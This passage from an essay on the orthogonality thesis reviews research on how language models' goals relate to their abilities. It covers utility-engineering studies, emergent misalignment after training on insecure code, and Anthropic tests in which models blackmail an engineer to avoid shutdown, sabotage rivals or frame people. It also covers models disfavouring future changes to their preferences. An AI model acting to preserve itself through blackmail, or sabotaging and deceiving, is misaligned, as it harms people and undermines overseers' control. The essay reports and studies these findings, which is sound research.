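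The essay also appeals to human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they ended up mapping the faint radiation left over from the early universe. On this view, intelligence broadens the goals it starts with. But people began with many vague urges and could not rewrite themselves to protect any of them, whereas an agent with one clear goal may have the motive and the means to preserve it. Human goals also haven't all broadened in the direction of more intelligence, since people built Las Vegas for gambling and entertainment.

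Another reply is that one winner could end the competition. A paperclip agent might get far enough ahead to disable every rival, after which a slightly inefficient goal would no longer put it at risk. The essay treats this as the crux, and answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. But the winner could value intelligence as a means to those ends. If the paperclip agents in the example started with a lead of a thousand to one, then with a 1% disadvantage they would stay ahead for nearly 690 rounds, and they could use that time to end the competition. The danger from descendants is more serious, because copies whose goals had drifted could start it again.

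None of this counts against claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and the essay concedes that claim from the start. For the other claims, the essay describes some evidence that would count against its view, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in their ontology.

### Ties made by evolution

The goals an animal can represent depend on its model of the world, and natural selection shaped the model and the goals together. The worm C. elegans, which has 302 neurons, avoids places that are too hot or too cold, but it can't want a job, because nothing in its nervous system represents jobs. Its behaviour spreads its genes, but calling that its goal uses the word so broadly that a growing ice crystal would have a goal too.

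This does tie beliefs to goals, but Bostrom and Armstrong already allow for cases where a goal is too complicated for its holder. The shared history of an animal's beliefs and goals is evidence about which pairings evolution produces, not which are possible.

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* suggests a closer tie between belief and motivation. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, an internal substitute for natural selection has rejected the berry before it can kill the animal. The taste both warns of illness and motivates the animal to spit, rather like a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire. But people learn to like bitter coffee, so the same taste can stop motivating them to spit.

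Heylighen also has an argument that doesn't depend on biology. Like Taylor, he starts from the fact that no real agent can examine every possible plan. Even chess allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, and the real world allows far more. An intelligent agent therefore needs to know what is relevant before it starts to calculate. Heylighen thinks that values provide this knowledge, and that an agent with a single goal would have too many possibilities to consider.

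But what is relevant depends on the goal. Chess programs face this explosion of possibilities, and they beat every human player even though their only goal is to win. Heylighen could reply that chess has simple rules, and that a more open world requires many different values at once. Still, a paperclip agent could learn thousands of rules of thumb, such as keeping steel dry and avoiding lawsuits, and follow them all just to make more paperclips.

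Heylighen is most confident about large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Developers first pre-train such a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it to act as a helpful assistant, using examples of good answers or rewards for giving them. Human writing expresses knowledge and values together, so the model learns both. Asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will produce something like "morally wrong". Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, and that they would never propose feeding people into a paperclip factory. But the writing they learn from also contains many villains, including artificial ones.

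### Do larger models have more similar preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. Then they looked for a utility function that would predict the choices:

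P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is the average utility of an event, σ² measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two events differ by 1 in average utility and each has a σ² of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices within each pair would make a quarter of all sets of three events circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

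This supports Taylor's view that intelligence goes with coherence, but it links ability to the form of preferences, not their content. A model that chooses a description of one event over another also need not be disposed to bring about the event it chose. The method did reveal some preferences that the models wouldn't report. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, though when asked directly it may deny preferring people from one country to those from another.

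One experiment found a tie between beliefs and desires, but of a kind everyone accepts. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 simple situations in which each of two starting points could lead to a good or a bad outcome, with different probabilities. The larger models valued each starting point roughly according to where it was likely to lead. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The models seem to have valued the starting points as means, just as the paperclip agent values wire.

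Larger models also had more similar preferences, which looks like the worst finding for orthogonality. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text, a simpler explanation than intelligence leading every mind towards the same values. Two students who become more expert in the same textbooks will also agree more often, even if the textbooks are wrong. To find out whether ability has an effect of its own, researchers would have to train equally capable models on writings that express very different values.

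Claim 4 could be true even if ability did have such an effect, because a correlation among 23 models trained on human text is evidence only about which pairings are common in such models.

The larger models also gave lower ratings to descriptions of their preferences being reversed in future. This fits the argument that intelligent agents protect their goals, so it gives claim 5 a little support. But Mazeika and colleagues don't take these ratings to show that present models actively resist such changes.

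### Training on bad code

Training a model in one narrow skill can change its other conduct, which we might not expect if ability and goals were completely separate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

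Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as teaching material. Neither had this effect, so the flaws in the code weren't enough by themselves. The apparent reason for writing it also mattered. A natural explanation is that the model had learned a pattern from human writing, in which people who secretly sabotage a customer's program tend to be unpleasant in other ways too.

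*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that code isn't essential. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained the model on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misbehaviour, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on secure and insecure code in four families of models, using 30 answers to each of eight open questions. All four gave worse answers to these questions after training on insecure code.

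Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions bring out much more misbehaviour than others after the narrow training. They could partly predict which ones from a model's internal activity before that training, even when the model had only been pre-trained. This suggests that the narrow training made use of connections between different kinds of bad conduct that were largely there already.

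Such connections link one kind of conduct to another. They don't show that any belief requires a goal, and the training data probably produced them. Gao and Wolitzky's *Training for Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect connections of this sort. In its model, an employer trains an agent to act in certain ways in some situations. The agent adjusts its preferences to fit this training, without moving too far from its old ones, and acts on the new preferences everywhere else. The training can therefore change how the agent acts in situations it never covered. If the agent could adopt any pattern of preferences, this wider effect would vanish, because the agent could fit its preferences to the trained situations and leave the rest as they were.

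When narrow training changes a model's behavior broadly, its preferences are probably connected in ways that limit how they can change. But this limit applies to one kind of training on one kind of model, and a model with a different history might have different connections between its preferences.

The connections can also be weaker than they look. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. After this second round of training, the misbehaviour almost disappeared on the standard test. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, it returned with low probability on two of the eight questions.

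### Teaching reasons

The company Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has tried to spread good conduct in a similar way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe tests in which a model faces a fictional dilemma. In one, it learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers trained copies of it on different material, which they measured in tokens, units about the size of a short word:

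| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| about as many, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material about the AI's own dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Training on dilemmas like the test's improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The model trained on advice, however, did best in an audit of this kind.

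In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, without using examples of the model's own conduct. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing a link between beliefs and goals. The models were trained on documents containing facts about what Claude is like, and those that remembered the facts better also tended to blackmail less. Nagel might say that a new belief produced a new motive. A Humean could answer that the models were already disposed to act as Claude would and only learned what that involved. Or the documents may have made both the correct answers and the good conduct more likely, without either producing the other.

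The training data seems to have made this tie too, but only loosely. After training, the models still answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". So a model could describe Claude's values without consistently giving them as its own. The original misbehaviour also seems to have come from text. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

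A model can acquire traits from another model whose answers it is trained on. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from answers written by a "teacher" model. It was often confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. Filtering out the bad examples worked poorly, but for certain small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers removed both problems. Because both traits came largely from the same teacher, a correlation across models between false beliefs about the date and blackmail would not by itself show that the beliefs caused the conduct.

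Training for good behaviour doesn't always generalise as well as it did in Kutasov's experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that a model can learn to act on a value in one setting without acting on it in others, even when it knows enough to recognise that the value applies, but it isn't evidence of either kind of tie. Researchers can't yet predict which training will generalise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common while a model learns from rewards, so that people can test arguments like Land's.

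Other experiments change a model's conduct and check what happens to its abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of a model, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced each kind while largely preserving the model's general capability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. So a model can be more or less deceptive at roughly the same level of ability, as we would expect if claim 4 is true. But these are small differences between assistants that learned from similar text, much smaller than the difference between any of them and a model whose only goal is to make paperclips.
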